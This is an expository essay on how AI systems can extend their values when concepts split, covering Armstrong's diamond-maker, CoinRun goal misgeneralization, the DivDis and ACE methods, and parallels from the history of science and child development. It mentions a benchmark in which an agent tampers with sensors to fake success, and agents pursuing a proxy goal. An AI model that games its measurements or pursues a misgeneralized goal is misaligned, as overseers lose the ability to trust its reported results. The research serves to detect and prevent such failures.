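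Suppose the act is to bring a friend something warm, which has an 80% chance of meaning a heater and a 20% chance of meaning a chili pepper. The agent thinks that after reflection it is equally likely to value the heater and the pepper at 10 and 10, at 12.5 and 0, or at 7.5 and 20. The weighted average is 10 each time, so the reflection principle holds. But after reflection the agent can choose the better gift, which is worth 10, 12.5 or 20, for an average of about 14.2. Reflection is therefore worth about 4.2, and the agent should skip it if its drawbacks outweigh that gain. London and Mohseni add that if each further refinement is worth less than the one before, the agent should continue until the expected gain no longer makes up for the drawbacks.

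All of the gain comes from choosing between the children. If the agent has to take whatever warm thing comes along, and no decision depends on which kind it is, knowing the separate values doesn't help and the average stays at 10.

The theorem also shows a problem with the inheritance rule. An agent that always gives each child concept the parent's value knows in advance that u₁ and u₂ will be equal. This violates the assumption that they might differ, so the agent has nothing to gain from refining its values. Inheritance works better as a starting point that the agent can revise on reflection.

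### Can an agent trust its future valuation?

The main argument for the reflection principle is that if an agent expects to value an act less after thinking about it, it should value the act less already. Without the principle, the theorem can fail. If the agent values warm gifts at 10 but expects to value both gifts at 6 after reflection, it does not expect to gain by its later standards.

However, the principle requires the agent to have expectations about distinctions it hasn't yet drawn. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, argue that people can expect their awareness to grow, and learn when this is likely, without being able to predict what they will become aware of. That makes the requirement less strange, but their book takes the agent's basic values as given. London and Mohseni need the agent to have expectations about the values themselves, including how far apart the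 children's values might be, since that determines how much reflection is worth.

A second difficulty is that an agent can be right on average about its future valuations even if those valuations are unreliable. Suppose both gifts are really worth 10, but hasty reflection raises or lowers the agent's valuation of each by 2, independently and with equal probability. The expected weighted average is still 10, so the reflection principle holds, and u₁ and u₂ can differ. The higher valuation is 12 three times out of four and 8 otherwise, for an average of 11. The theorem therefore gives an expected gain of 1, although either gift is really worth 10. The theorem treats u₁ and u₂ as the agent's true values, so anyone who thinks that careful valuations can still be mistaken should expect a smaller gain.

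The cause of the change in valuation also matters. London and Mohseni consider only changes that make an agent's existing commitments more precise, not experiences that transform a person's preferences. If a heater salesman guides the reflection, the agent has no good reason to defer to the result, even if it expects the average to stay at 10.

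## What can a system do when its old value does not settle the new cases?

Stuart Armstrong has argued that some ontological crises have no correct answer. In his example, an agent learns to make diamonds when all the carbon it meets is carbon-12, the ordinary kind. Its training examples mark carbon-12 as good if it has the structure of diamond and bad otherwise, and mark all other elements as bad. The agent then encounters carbon-13, which has one more neutron. Its training is consistent both with treating carbon-13 like carbon-12, so that only the structure matters, and with treating it like the other elements, so that it is always bad.

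Any method that picks one of them therefore adds an assumption. The inheritance rule assumes that the value belonged to "carbon" and not to "carbon-12". De Blanc's method assumes that things that behave alike should have similar values, which favours carbon-13 because it forms the same chemical bonds. These may be good assumptions, but somebody has to choose them. Armstrong concludes that extending a goal to a new ontology is a question about values and has no formal answer.

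Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the diamond-maker, a standard example in this field, because its goal looks so easy to define. Yet the programmers may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, or where the agent's model of the world represents it. Even if they solved both problems and could point to every carbon-12 atom in the model, they would still have to decide whether carbon-13 counts.

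Arbital suggests separating the formal part of the problem from the borderline cases. The formal part would transfer the goal to at least carbon-12 and identify other isotopes (forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons) as cases to ask about. Armstrong's argument applies only to the borderline cases. The training examples establish that carbon-12 counts, so a translation of the goal that excluded it would be wrong.

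### What the diamonds were for

Armstrong thinks the example misleads people because it leaves out most of what would help a real agent decide. If the agent makes diamonds for wedding rings, carbon-13 will do, since the ring looks the same. If it makes them to earn money, the answer depends on what buyers will pay.

An agent without a larger purpose may still have other values. One that also likes beauty could accept carbon-13, while one that cares strongly about purity could exclude it. Such values give weaker guidance, because liking beauty doesn't imply anything about isotopes. The agent or its designer may also have preferences about how to extend preferences, such as a wish to ignore differences that nobody could notice.

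A commenter on Arbital's page also blamed the diamond example, but for a different reason. The commenter argued that because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write the goal directly into a fixed model of the world. The commenter thought this approach would not work even for diamonds, let alone for human values.

These replies work well for people, who usually know why they want something, but they help less with a trained network. A reward model gives a score without recording what the score is for, so developers would have to supply the larger purpose. A larger purpose also rests on concepts, and those can split too.

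### What the word "carbon" refers to

Perhaps the old concept already covered carbon-13, even though the agent didn't know it. This reply draws on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's work on words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "gold". Ian Hacking, in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's*, stresses how far their theories differ, but both philosophers hold that such a word gets its meaning from the things it refers to, not from a description.

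Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid its people call "water" is a different compound, XYZ. In his view, XYZ is not water, even if nobody can yet tell the two apart. In the same way, the diamond-maker's concept could refer to whatever kind of substance its samples belonged to. Scientific research would then reveal what the concept had covered all along.

The agent's samples are hard to interpret because they belonged to two kinds, carbon and carbon-12. *Externalism without Essentialism* describes a strong form of realism in which natural kinds are divisions in nature that don't depend on anyone's interests, and a thing can belong to two kinds only if one is a subclass of the other. Carbon-12 is a subclass of carbon, so even this strict view allows the samples to belong to both, and it doesn't determine which kind they stood for. A chemist interested in bonds has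 a reason to choose carbon, while a physicist interested in nuclei may have a reason to choose carbon-12.

Jade is a real example. For centuries the Chinese treasured a stone that mineralogists now call nephrite. Near the end of the 18th century, a large shipment of jadeite, a similar stone with a different composition, reached China. Buyers could tell by the feel that it was a different material, but they called it "new jade" and used it much as they used the old. Chemists worked out in the 1860s that the two are distinct minerals. Both are still called jade, and jadeite is now the more valuable.

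If the original samples fixed what "jade" meant, jadeite should have counted as an imitation. People knew the stones differed but called both of them jade anyway. Philosophers still disagree about whether jade is a natural kind, but its chemistry clearly didn't force that decision. Buyers also came to value jadeite more than the original stone, although inheriting that stone's value would have made the two equal and a strict reading of the word would have made jadeite worthless. So even a settled answer about what a word refers to may leave open how valuable the thing is.

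### Going on with the old concepts

An agent could avoid translating its goal by continuing to evaluate everything in its original ontology. Arbital's classical-atom agent does this, which is why it ends up caring about an imaginary universe outside a simulation. Arbital adds that an agent that assigns zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves the same as one that believes in them but is indifferent to everything they contain. Keeping the old ontology therefore amounts to caring only about carbon that has no smaller parts.

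A milder version keeps the old concepts as one level of a richer model. Engineers think about an aeroplane's wings when they study its flight and about atoms when they study its metal. An agent could likewise keep "carbon" alongside "nucleus". When Arbital's page was written, nobody had proposed a formal account of reasoning with such multi-level models.

In Pärnpuu's example, a program that reads only letters has the goal of writing text as similar as possible to human text. It then learns about punctuation, which can change what a sentence means. Its measure of success stays the same, so it can compare its old and new models and keep the one that scores higher. Pärnpuu proposes running simulations of this kind whenever the context of a goal expands.

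This works because the goal did not refer to letters. The diamond-maker's goal does refer to carbon, so the result depends on how the agent recognises carbon. A detector that responds to chemical bonds and one that weighs atoms would both have passed every test in training, but the first would accept carbon-13 and the second would probably reject it.

A trained agent faces the same problem in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was moved, the agents tended to miss it and run to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards in training, and the agents kept pursuing whichever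 goal training had happened to produce.

### Values that have already generalised

In 2011 Armstrong ranked ontological crises by how dangerous they are, in a typology that Pärnpuu reproduces. He thought the worst case was a new utility function that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find the change hard to detect. A commenter objected that an agent has to extend its values to unfamiliar situations long before it reaches a crisis, and that if this goes well, it will very probably continue to go well.

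The CoinRun agents learned to play new levels competently, but the coin was in the same position in every training level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to pursue coins anywhere. Di Langosco and colleagues likewise found that agents ignored the coin less often when more of their training levels had randomly placed coins.

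Earlier success is therefore good evidence if it includes cases where the competing goals lead to different actions. The diamond-maker's earlier successes include no such cases. If it had learned other tasks in which isotopes made no difference, we would have some reason to expect it to accept carbon-13, but not to think that accepting it was right.

### Learning several concepts at once

Some researchers accept the ambiguity and try to make it visible. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use the title term to mean extending a concept to a new context while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Researchers in this line of work train several classifiers that agree on the old cases and differ on the new ones, then find out which one people meant.

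In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) explain the idea with pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can label every picture correctly using either the animal or the background. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which was intended.

Their method, DivDis, trains a network with several output layers, or heads, that share the earlier layers. Every head has to predict the training labels. The heads also process unlabelled pictures from the new setting, and on these the training pushes their predictions towards statistical independence. The quantity to minimise is

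Σ E(i) + λ₁ Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ Σ R(i)

Here E(i) is the error of head i on the training labels, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the other terms. R(i) discourages a head from giving every new picture the same label. I(i, j) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions ŷᵢ and ŷⱼ on the new pictures:

I(i, j) = D( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ)·p(ŷⱼ) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc's method also uses. The mutual information is 0 when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. Lee and colleagues didn't simply reward disagreement, because a head that always contradicted another would still depend on the same feature.

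After training, DivDis selects the new pictures on which the heads differ most. A person labels a few of them, and the system keeps the head that gets the most right.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds with no training pictures of birds in unusual places, so the training labels gave no evidence against judging by the background. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8% accuracy on the worst group, and using labels to select the better network raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis reached 82.4% with two heads. With four labels from the new setting, it did better than two other methods with 128.

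It was less successful on photographs of faces, where the training data did include some exceptions and its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. An older method reached 81.1% when researchers tuned it for worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing the groups, but only 40.6% when they tuned it for average accuracy.

### How often the concepts differ

DivDis implicitly assumes that the competing features are independent in the new cases. Suppose cows and camels are equally common in the new pictures, and so are grass and sand. If half the pictures show an animal in an unusual place, a head that correctly identifies the animal and one that correctly identifies the background share no mutual information, so the penalty is 0. If only 10% do, the two correct heads agree on 90% of the pictures. Their mutual information is then about 0.53 bits, so training pushes them away from the correct answers.

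Another method, D-BAT, has the opposite bias. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) trained models to agree on the training data and disagree on the new data. The method is best suited to concepts that differ on every new case.

The Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), described by Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), needs only a lower bound on the share of new cases on which the concepts differ. It finds the cases on which its heads already disagree most, up to that share, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those cases. It leaves the heads free to agree on the rest.

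The researchers varied the true share from 10% to 100% on six datasets. A version of ACE set for a share of at least 10% did best when the true share was 10%. A version set for at least 50% did best from 50% upwards but poorly below that. The researchers used labelled test data to match heads to concepts, so these results depend on somebody making that match correctly.

They also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds, whose training pictures include a few birds in unusual places. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the background column showing how well the method also learned the competing concept:

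| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, at least 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, at least 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

DivDis and the better version of ACE scored too closely on the worst group to rank them, given the variation in the results. However, ACE learned the background much more accurately, which matters if a person is to choose between the two concepts.

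Another test resembles Armstrong and Gorman's example of gas detectors. In a benchmark called "Diamond in a Vault", a model learns from sensor measurements, and in some of the harder examples an agent has tampered with the sensors. "The diamond is safe" and "the sensors report that it is safe" differ only in the tampered examples. ACE distinguished real successes from faked ones almost as well as the best specialised method, with an AUROC within 0.01, without the untrusted measurements that method used. On a second dataset, of generated stories, the specialised method did better.

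Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum share is hard to set and that heads can learn to disagree about something irrelevant. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* found that choosing the second-best learning algorithm could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, that the best choice depended on the unlabelled data, and that adding more hypotheses didn't solve the problem. *DIVERSE* (2026) generates alternatives with less computation by adjusting a trained image classifier, without retraining it, to find variants that are about equally accurate but make different predictions.

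None of these methods refutes Armstrong's argument. Given unlabelled samples of carbon-13, one head might learn "carbon" and another "carbon-12", but a person would still have to supply the label used to choose between them.

### One bit of advice in CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE to the game of the same name. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a simple program that only moved right, which often ran into the coin on its way. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

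The ACE agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and compared its observations with its training data. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could then look at an image that scored highly under each function and choose the correct function, which gives the agent one bit of information. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

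The person's choice was useful, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the ACE agent also practised on levels with randomly placed coins and the standard agent did not. A fairer control would have given the standard agent the same practice while rewarding it for going right. The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

### Acting cautiously under every reading

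A system that cannot ask anyone which reading is correct can look for actions that do reasonably well under every reading. In the game CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues built a "prudent" agent that maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. It got the coin in 65.42% of levels, about 10 percentage points more than the program that always moved right and about 6 fewer than the agent with human advice.

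A stricter policy maximises the worst result instead of the average. Suppose the diamond-maker has three options and gives each diamond a value of 1, if it counts:

| Option | If carbon-13 counts | If it doesn't | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 diamonds of carbon-12 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 250 diamonds of carbon-13 | 250 | 0 | 125 | 0 |
| 80 of carbon-12 and 100 of carbon-13 | 180 | 80 | 130 | 80 |

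An agent that maximises the average takes the third option, and one that maximises the worst case takes the first. If carbon-13 does count, the agent maximising the average has given up 70 diamonds and the agent maximising the worst case has given up 150.

Averaging requires a common scale, which separately learned reward functions may lack. If the strict reading gave each diamond 10 points instead of 1, the first option would average 550 and the third 490, so the agent would switch to the first. The agent also needs a probability for each reading, and its training doesn't provide one.

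The worst-case policy depends heavily on which readings are on the list. The longer the list, the more likely it is that every useful action is bad under at least one reading, which leaves the agent able to do very little. To limit this problem, Armstrong has suggested that an agent become cautious only when its readings diverge, and more cautious the further they diverge.

He has also considered penalising situations that would have been improbable in training. Suppose an AI system learns to tell happy people from sad ones. All its examples are human, so they don't teach it that replacing people with cheerful humanoid robots is wrong. A penalty for improbable situations would rule this out, but it would also penalise harmless changes, such as the date being later than any in the training data. Someone would have to list the features that may change, which again means judging which features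 matter.

### Asking people

Arbital recommends that an agent ask its programmers about an ambiguity instead of optimising for a probabilistic mixture of the possible meanings, especially if the meanings call for different strategies. DivDis and the advised CoinRun agent both do a simple version of this, and they show that a few labels can be enough if the system asks about the right cases. Asking about randomly chosen cases uses more labels, because all the heads agree on many of them.

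However, the concept of a programmer can itself become unclear. An agent that identifies its programmers as things made of classical atoms will not find them once it believes that the world consists of quantum fields. The commenter on Arbital's page doubted that this would be a serious problem, because an agent must have learned what a programmer is from its perceptions and can use the same process again under the new physics. This seems right for a system that learns its concepts from data, but it is little help to one whose designers wrote the definition by hand.

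People may also have no answer to give. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but didn't express in enough detail from preferences that are themselves undefined. In the first case, such as the cow in the desert, more feedback is enough. In the second, asking ten people might produce ten improvised answers, and the agent would need some way to settle the matter beyond collecting them. How much to care about chimpanzees may be an example of the second case, since, as Arbital notes, we can know all about their brains and still be unsure.

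The form of the question also limits the answer. A person who sees two images from CoinRun can choose only between the rewards the system has found, so their answer will select one of them even if neither is right.

### Noticing that there is a question

A system can be cautious or ask for help only if it detects that the old value has become ambiguous, and neural networks often don't. According to *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), they tend to make confident predictions even on inputs unlike anything in their training data, and misleading correlations in that data make such inputs harder to detect. For example, a network that recognises water birds by the water could confidently classify a picture of an empty lake as a water bird.

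Many methods for correcting such mistakes also assume that someone has already found them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several, and all but one needed labels for the groups in which the spurious correlation holds or fails. Subclass discovery can sometimes find these groups in the network's own representations.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, identified the exceptions another way. A trained network handles typical examples by a shared rule but fits each exception individually, so a small, fixed change to the input flips its predictions far more often for exceptions. Using the exceptions found this way to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% achieved with true group labels. But this method requires exceptions in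 the training data, and the diamond-maker's training data contained no carbon-13.

For entirely new cases, disagreement between several models can serve as a warning. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) describes this as one of the main uses of a diverse set of models. But it notes that one existing way to produce such a set, training the models to disagree on unfamiliar samples, takes a lot of computing. That method also requires someone to provide the unfamiliar samples. DivDis and ACE need them too, so their users must already have collected cases from the new setting, even if they don't know what is new about them.

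Armstrong suggests that each time its model changes, a system should check whether the possible extensions of its reward still agree. In his example, a robot sorts red cubes from blue eggs. It later learns that all the cubes in its training contained palladium and all the eggs vanadium, and then it finds red cubes that contain vanadium. Sorting by colour and sorting by metal now give different results, so the robot has found an ambiguity that neither it nor its trainers knew about during training.

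The robot can do this only because it has learned to detect the metals. Pärnpuu makes the same point with an example from genetics, in which an agent that knows of only one genetic basis for an eye colour won't realise that its category has several. Likewise, a diamond-maker whose instruments detect only chemical bonds would build carbon-13 into its diamonds without any disagreement among its classifiers.

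## What do the history of science and child development show about conceptual change?

Scientists and children have often been unable to tell two kinds of thing apart, like the diamond-maker whose instruments cannot distinguish two kinds of carbon. Historians and psychologists have studied how they learned to make such distinctions. Nearly all of these studies measure beliefs, so they are only indirect evidence about values. Conservation is an exception, because threat ratings and trade bans apply to species, and biologists sometimes change their minds about which animals form a species.

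### Heat and temperature

Students of Galileo founded the Accademia del Cimento in Florence in 1657. Its members were the first group to study heat systematically with thermometers. According to Museo Galileo's *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento*, the thermometer they preferred for the weather contained alcohol and had a scale of 50 degrees. It read 13.5 degrees in melting ice and about 40 in the summer sun.

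In 1983 the psychologists Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey argued that the Florentine experimenters had one concept, "degree of heat", where modern physics has two, temperature and amount of heat. Carey (1988) summarises the case in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*. Amounts of heat add up, but temperatures do not, so a cup of water at 80°F and a cup at 100°F make two cups at 90°F. The Florentines' degree of heat had features of both, since it was an intensity that people could feel and a strength that produced effects such as boiling. In their writings the phrase sometimes refers to temperature and sometimes to an amount of heat.

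Explaining what happens when different substances exchange heat takes more than one concept. A kilogram of water at 20°C mixed with a kilogram of water at 80°C settles at 50°C. If a kilogram of mercury at 80°C replaces the hot water, the mixture settles at about 22°C. Someone whose only concept was degree of heat would expect the same result both times, because a thermometer gives the same reading in the hot water and the hot mercury.

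The chemist Joseph Black solved this problem in 1760. *After chemistry and electricity, heat* describes how an experiment by Fahrenheit, which showed that water and mercury have different heating effects, helped to guide him. *After chemistry and electricity, heat* credits Black with recognising that substances have different capacities for heat. In modern notation,

Q = m·c·ΔT

where Q is the heat a body gains, m its mass, ΔT its rise in temperature and c its specific heat. Mercury's c is about a thirtieth of water's. The equation needs separate symbols for heat and temperature, so nobody could have stated it in terms of the degree of heat.

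Using one word for two things does not prove that someone has a single concept. They may lack one of the concepts, or have both and wrongly believe that the two always rise and fall together. Wiser and Carey therefore looked at how the experimenters used the idea of heat in their explanations. Black explained some things by the amount of heat (how much it takes to melt snow) and others by temperature (the point at which water freezes), and he had laws connecting the two. The Florentines never used the two separately or asked how they were related.

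However, the academy published only one book, and Giannini (2023) notes that it left out the geometrical demonstrations members used when discussing heat and cold. Boschiero, in *Natural philosophical contention inside the Accademia del Cimento*, argues from unpublished letters and manuscripts that the members built only experiments they could interpret in support of their own theories. Some of what looks like a limit in their concepts may therefore have been a choice about what to test.

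This split also differs from the split of fat into saturated and unsaturated fat, which divide the cases of fat between them. Every warm object has both a temperature and an amount of heat. The inheritance rule and the averaging condition depend on the new concepts dividing up the old concept's cases, so neither applies directly here.

Suppose someone has a rule to keep away from anything with a high degree of heat. A spark from a sparkler can be hotter than 1,000°C but contains very little heat, while a bath at 40°C contains a great deal and is harmless. If the rule was meant to prevent burns, the new rule has to use both temperature and heat, because a burn depends on how hot the object is and how much heat it can deliver.

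### Newtonian mass

Sometimes a later theory has two quantities that each fit part of what an older term meant. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field used "mass" in Newton's physics as his example. Newtonians believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same for every observer. In relativity no single quantity does both. Rest mass, m₀, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass, which gives the momentum when multiplied by velocity, is

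m = m₀/√(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the body's speed and c here is the speed of light. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the two differ by about five parts in a billion. At 60% of the speed of light they differ by 25%.

Field concluded that there is no fact about which of the two quantities Newtonians meant by "mass". The word partially refers to both, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. On Field's account, a Newtonian sentence about mass is true if it is true on both readings, false if false on both, and neither true nor false otherwise. John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in 1977 that Newtonian mass was rest mass.

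Field's rule can apply to values. Suppose an agent wants to collect as much mass as possible. It should prefer a tonne of rock at rest to half a tonne at rest, because the tonne has more mass on both readings. But rock with a rest mass of 0.9 tonnes, moving at 60% of the speed of light, has a relativistic mass of 1.125 tonnes. Whether the agent should prefer it to a tonne at rest depends on which reading of "mass" is used, and the old goal doesn't specify one. Armstrong reached the same conclusion about carbon-13.

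### Can a later theory translate an earlier one?

Paul Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that some successive scientific theories are incommensurable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Feyerabend meant that the main concepts of one theory could be neither defined in the basic terms of the other nor linked to them by a correct empirical statement. One of his examples was the concept of mass in Newton's and Einstein's theories.

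In a passage quoted in *Meaning spaces*, Kuhn denies that Newton's laws follow from Einstein's at low speeds. He argues that the equations physicists derive for low speeds still refer to Einstein's mass, which can turn into energy, while the total of Newton's mass never changes. The derived equations are therefore not Newton's laws unless one reinterprets Newton's terms.

Philip Kitcher replies that a historian can translate an old term one use at a time. Kitcher (1982) uses "reference potential" to mean the several ways scientists fix what a term refers to. Carey illustrates this with phlogiston, a substance that 18th-century chemists thought things gave off when they burned. When these chemists wrote about "dephlogisticated air", they sometimes meant oxygen and sometimes air with extra oxygen, and a historian can usually tell which from the context.

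Kuhn replied that translating an old term with different words in different places preserves what the term refers to but produces a disjointed text. It also hides the old chemists' belief that everything dephlogisticated shared an essential property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Kuhn still thought incommensurable theories could be compared. In his view, historians understand an old theory by learning its language, much as an anthropologist would.

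A third approach is to look for relations that survive the change. The equation for Q, the quantity of heat, remained in use after scientists stopped believing that heat is a fluid called caloric. Structural realism is the view that such relations are what successful theories get right. In *A Frame-Theoretic Analysis of Two Rival Conceptions of Heat*, Votsis and Schurz test this view against two of the caloric theory's successes. De Blanc's method for translating a goal depends on a similar idea, since it matches states by how they behave.

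People can often pass on a value without fully translating the concept it rests on. For example, chemists can keep a laboratory rule against having dephlogisticated air near a flame by translating each use of the term separately, as "pure oxygen" or "oxygen-rich air", because both make fires burn harder. Kuhn's objection matters more if someone valued the property itself that these gases were supposed to share, because nothing in modern chemistry corresponds to it.

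### Weight and density

Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder had suggested that young children fuse size with weight. In *On differentiation*, Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985) looked for undivided concepts like this in 78 children aged 3 to 9. They asked the children whether various cubes would fit into a box, and whether they would make a foam bridge collapse onto a toy alligator. Some cubes were large but light, and others small but heavy. The children made only 11 errors in 624 predictions about the box. They made more errors about the bridge, but were no more likely to make them when size and weight conflicted, so they evidently had separate concepts of size and weight.

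Weight and density gave a different result. The children first learned that a steel block is heavier than an aluminium block of the same size. They then sorted ten covered blocks into a steel family and an aluminium family. The largest aluminium blocks weighed more than the smallest steel ones, so a child who went by weight alone would put some in the wrong family. In two further tasks, children picked the steel block from a pair and said which of two cylinders was made of "a heavier kind of stuff". The table combines the three tasks and gives the percentage of children in each group:

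| Age | Weight alone, or no clear pattern | Weight and density mixed | Density distinct from weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 17 | 83 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| 8–9 | 0 | 33 | 67 |

Children in the mixed group sometimes allowed for a block's size and sometimes went by weight alone. Smith and colleagues concluded that children start with a concept of weight that does not include density at all. "Heavy for its size" then becomes part of that concept, and only later becomes a separate concept. On this account, children learn the undivided concept of weight and density, which Piaget and Inhelder had taken as the starting point.

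Related concepts changed over the same years. Three-quarters of the 4- to 6-year-olds said a piece of Styrofoam weighed nothing, usually because it felt like nothing. Three-quarters of the 8- and 9-year-olds said it weighed a tiny bit, because everything has to weigh something.

Kloos et al. (2010) dispute this kind of interpretation in *Situated Naïve Physics*. They argue that the constraints of a task determine what children know about density, so a wrong answer need not come from a stable misconception. The 1985 results partly support this argument. Children made almost twice as many weight errors when they compared two blocks directly as when they sorted the same blocks one at a time. Those with mixed patterns also sorted better just after handling a block of similar size in the other metal.

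Smith and colleagues say these differences arise because the undivided concept has two components and different tasks bring out different ones. The data do not rule out either view. The researchers also tested different children at each age, in groups of 12 or 18, and did not follow any child through the supposed stages.

### What children mean by "alive"

Carey's other case study covers ages 4 to 10 and includes a split and a merge. Piaget found that children under about 6 or 7 often say that the sun, the wind or a bicycle is alive. Carey thinks they are answering a different question from the one adults ask, because they have not yet separated "dead" from "inanimate". When she asked preschoolers for examples of things that are not alive, they named George Washington, monsters and pictures, but not tables or chairs. In 1940 Russell and Dennis asked children whether things such as cars were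 "alive or dead", a question that makes little sense to an adult, and got the same results as Piaget.

Carey also recorded conversations with her daughter Eliza. At about 3 years and 8 months, Eliza found it funny that people can see statues although statues are not alive, because her grandfather was dead and she could not see him. One child's remarks are weak evidence, but they illustrate how a child can confuse being not alive with being dead.

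On Carey's account, preschoolers see animals as beings that act and plants as inactive things like rocks. By the age of 10, children have merged the two under a single concept, "living thing", which plays no part in the younger children's thinking. Carey argues that the preschoolers' concepts and the 10-year-olds' are locally incommensurable, because several splits and merges happen together. She concedes that children have no word like "phlogiston" that adults cannot define at all.

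Later experiments suggest that children begin to merge the concepts of animal and plant at a younger age. Inagaki and Hatano reported in 1996 that many 5-year-olds already recognise that animals and plants share features such as growth. In 2008 Leddon, Waxman and Medin found that children included plants more often when asked about "living things" than when asked what is "alive", so the wording explains some of the earlier results. Some of the older division also persists into adulthood. In a 2009 study by Goldberg and Thompson-Schill, even biology professors took longer to classify plants as living than to classify animals as living.

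Learning that plants are alive does not seem to make people value them as they value animals. Few adults feel the same about slicing a lettuce as about killing a rabbit. This is probably because people still have a separate concept of an animal after they group animals and plants together as living things, so a value attached to that concept can stay attached to it.

### How people build new concepts

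It is hard to see how a child with no concept of density could hypothesize that density differs from weight. The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that such concepts must be innate. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, instead proposes a learning process she calls Quinian bootstrapping. The learner first picks up a set of words or symbols that get almost all their meaning from their relations to one another, then gradually gives them content by comparing this structure with things she already understands.

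Counting is Carey's main example. Children can recite the number words soon after their second birthday, but at first the list means no more to them than the alphabet. They learn what "one" means, then "two" about 7 to 9 months later, and then "three" and "four". Eventually they notice that each word in the list stands for one more object than the word before it, and they extend the pattern to the remaining words.

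Carey describes a school course by Carol Smith in which the formula for density, D = W/V (weight divided by volume), has the same role as the number list. At first the students have no separate concepts to attach to D and W. They work with drawings in which boxes stand for volume and dots for weight, so density is the number of dots per box. Twelve dots in three boxes and twelve dots in six boxes represent objects of equal weight, but the first object is twice as dense. The students also have to explain how 50 grains of rice can have a measurable weight if, as many of them believe, one grain weighs nothing.

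Lance Rips and colleagues objected that the crucial step in learning to count does not follow from what the child knows. The first few number words fit both the ordinary numbers and a system that returns to the beginning after some later number. Carey's process therefore needs something else to make children prefer one extension over the other. Much as in this case, the CoinRun agents' training did not determine whether they would pursue the coin or the end of the level.

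If Carey is right, learners can know that a distinction exists before they understand it. That would make it more plausible that an agent could have expectations about how its values will divide, as London and Mohseni's theorem requires.

### Where networks differ

Some of this resembles learning in neural networks. Deep linear networks also learn broad distinctions before fine ones. A child who allows for size in one task but not in another is a little like a language model that has learned a new arrangement of words but uses it only with the right prompt. Researchers can also apply a version of Wiser and Carey's test for an undivided concept to networks, by checking whether training on contrasting examples separates two values.

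But networks adjust their weights gradually and do not need to start with symbols they cannot yet interpret. A language model also learns from text by people who already distinguish heat from temperature, so it need not discover the difference as Black did. A growing sparse dictionary is a poor model of how heat and temperature separated, because latents such as "labrador" and "poodle" divide the inputs between them, which is closer to how biologists divide a species.

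### Elephants and giraffes

The International Union for Conservation of Nature rates species' risk of extinction in its Red List. It used to treat African elephants as one species, which it rated Vulnerable. In 2021 it assessed them as two species and rated the savanna elephant Endangered and the forest elephant Critically Endangered, the highest-risk category for animals that still live in the wild. Savanna elephants had declined by at least 60% over 50 years and forest elephants by more than 86% over 31 years.

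Both new species received a worse rating than the old one, which the split cannot fully explain. Over any one period, a whole population's decline is the average of its parts' declines, weighted by their starting sizes, so it cannot be smaller than both. The 2021 data would probably have moved a single African elephant species to at least Endangered. But the split made the forest elephant's much greater danger visible.

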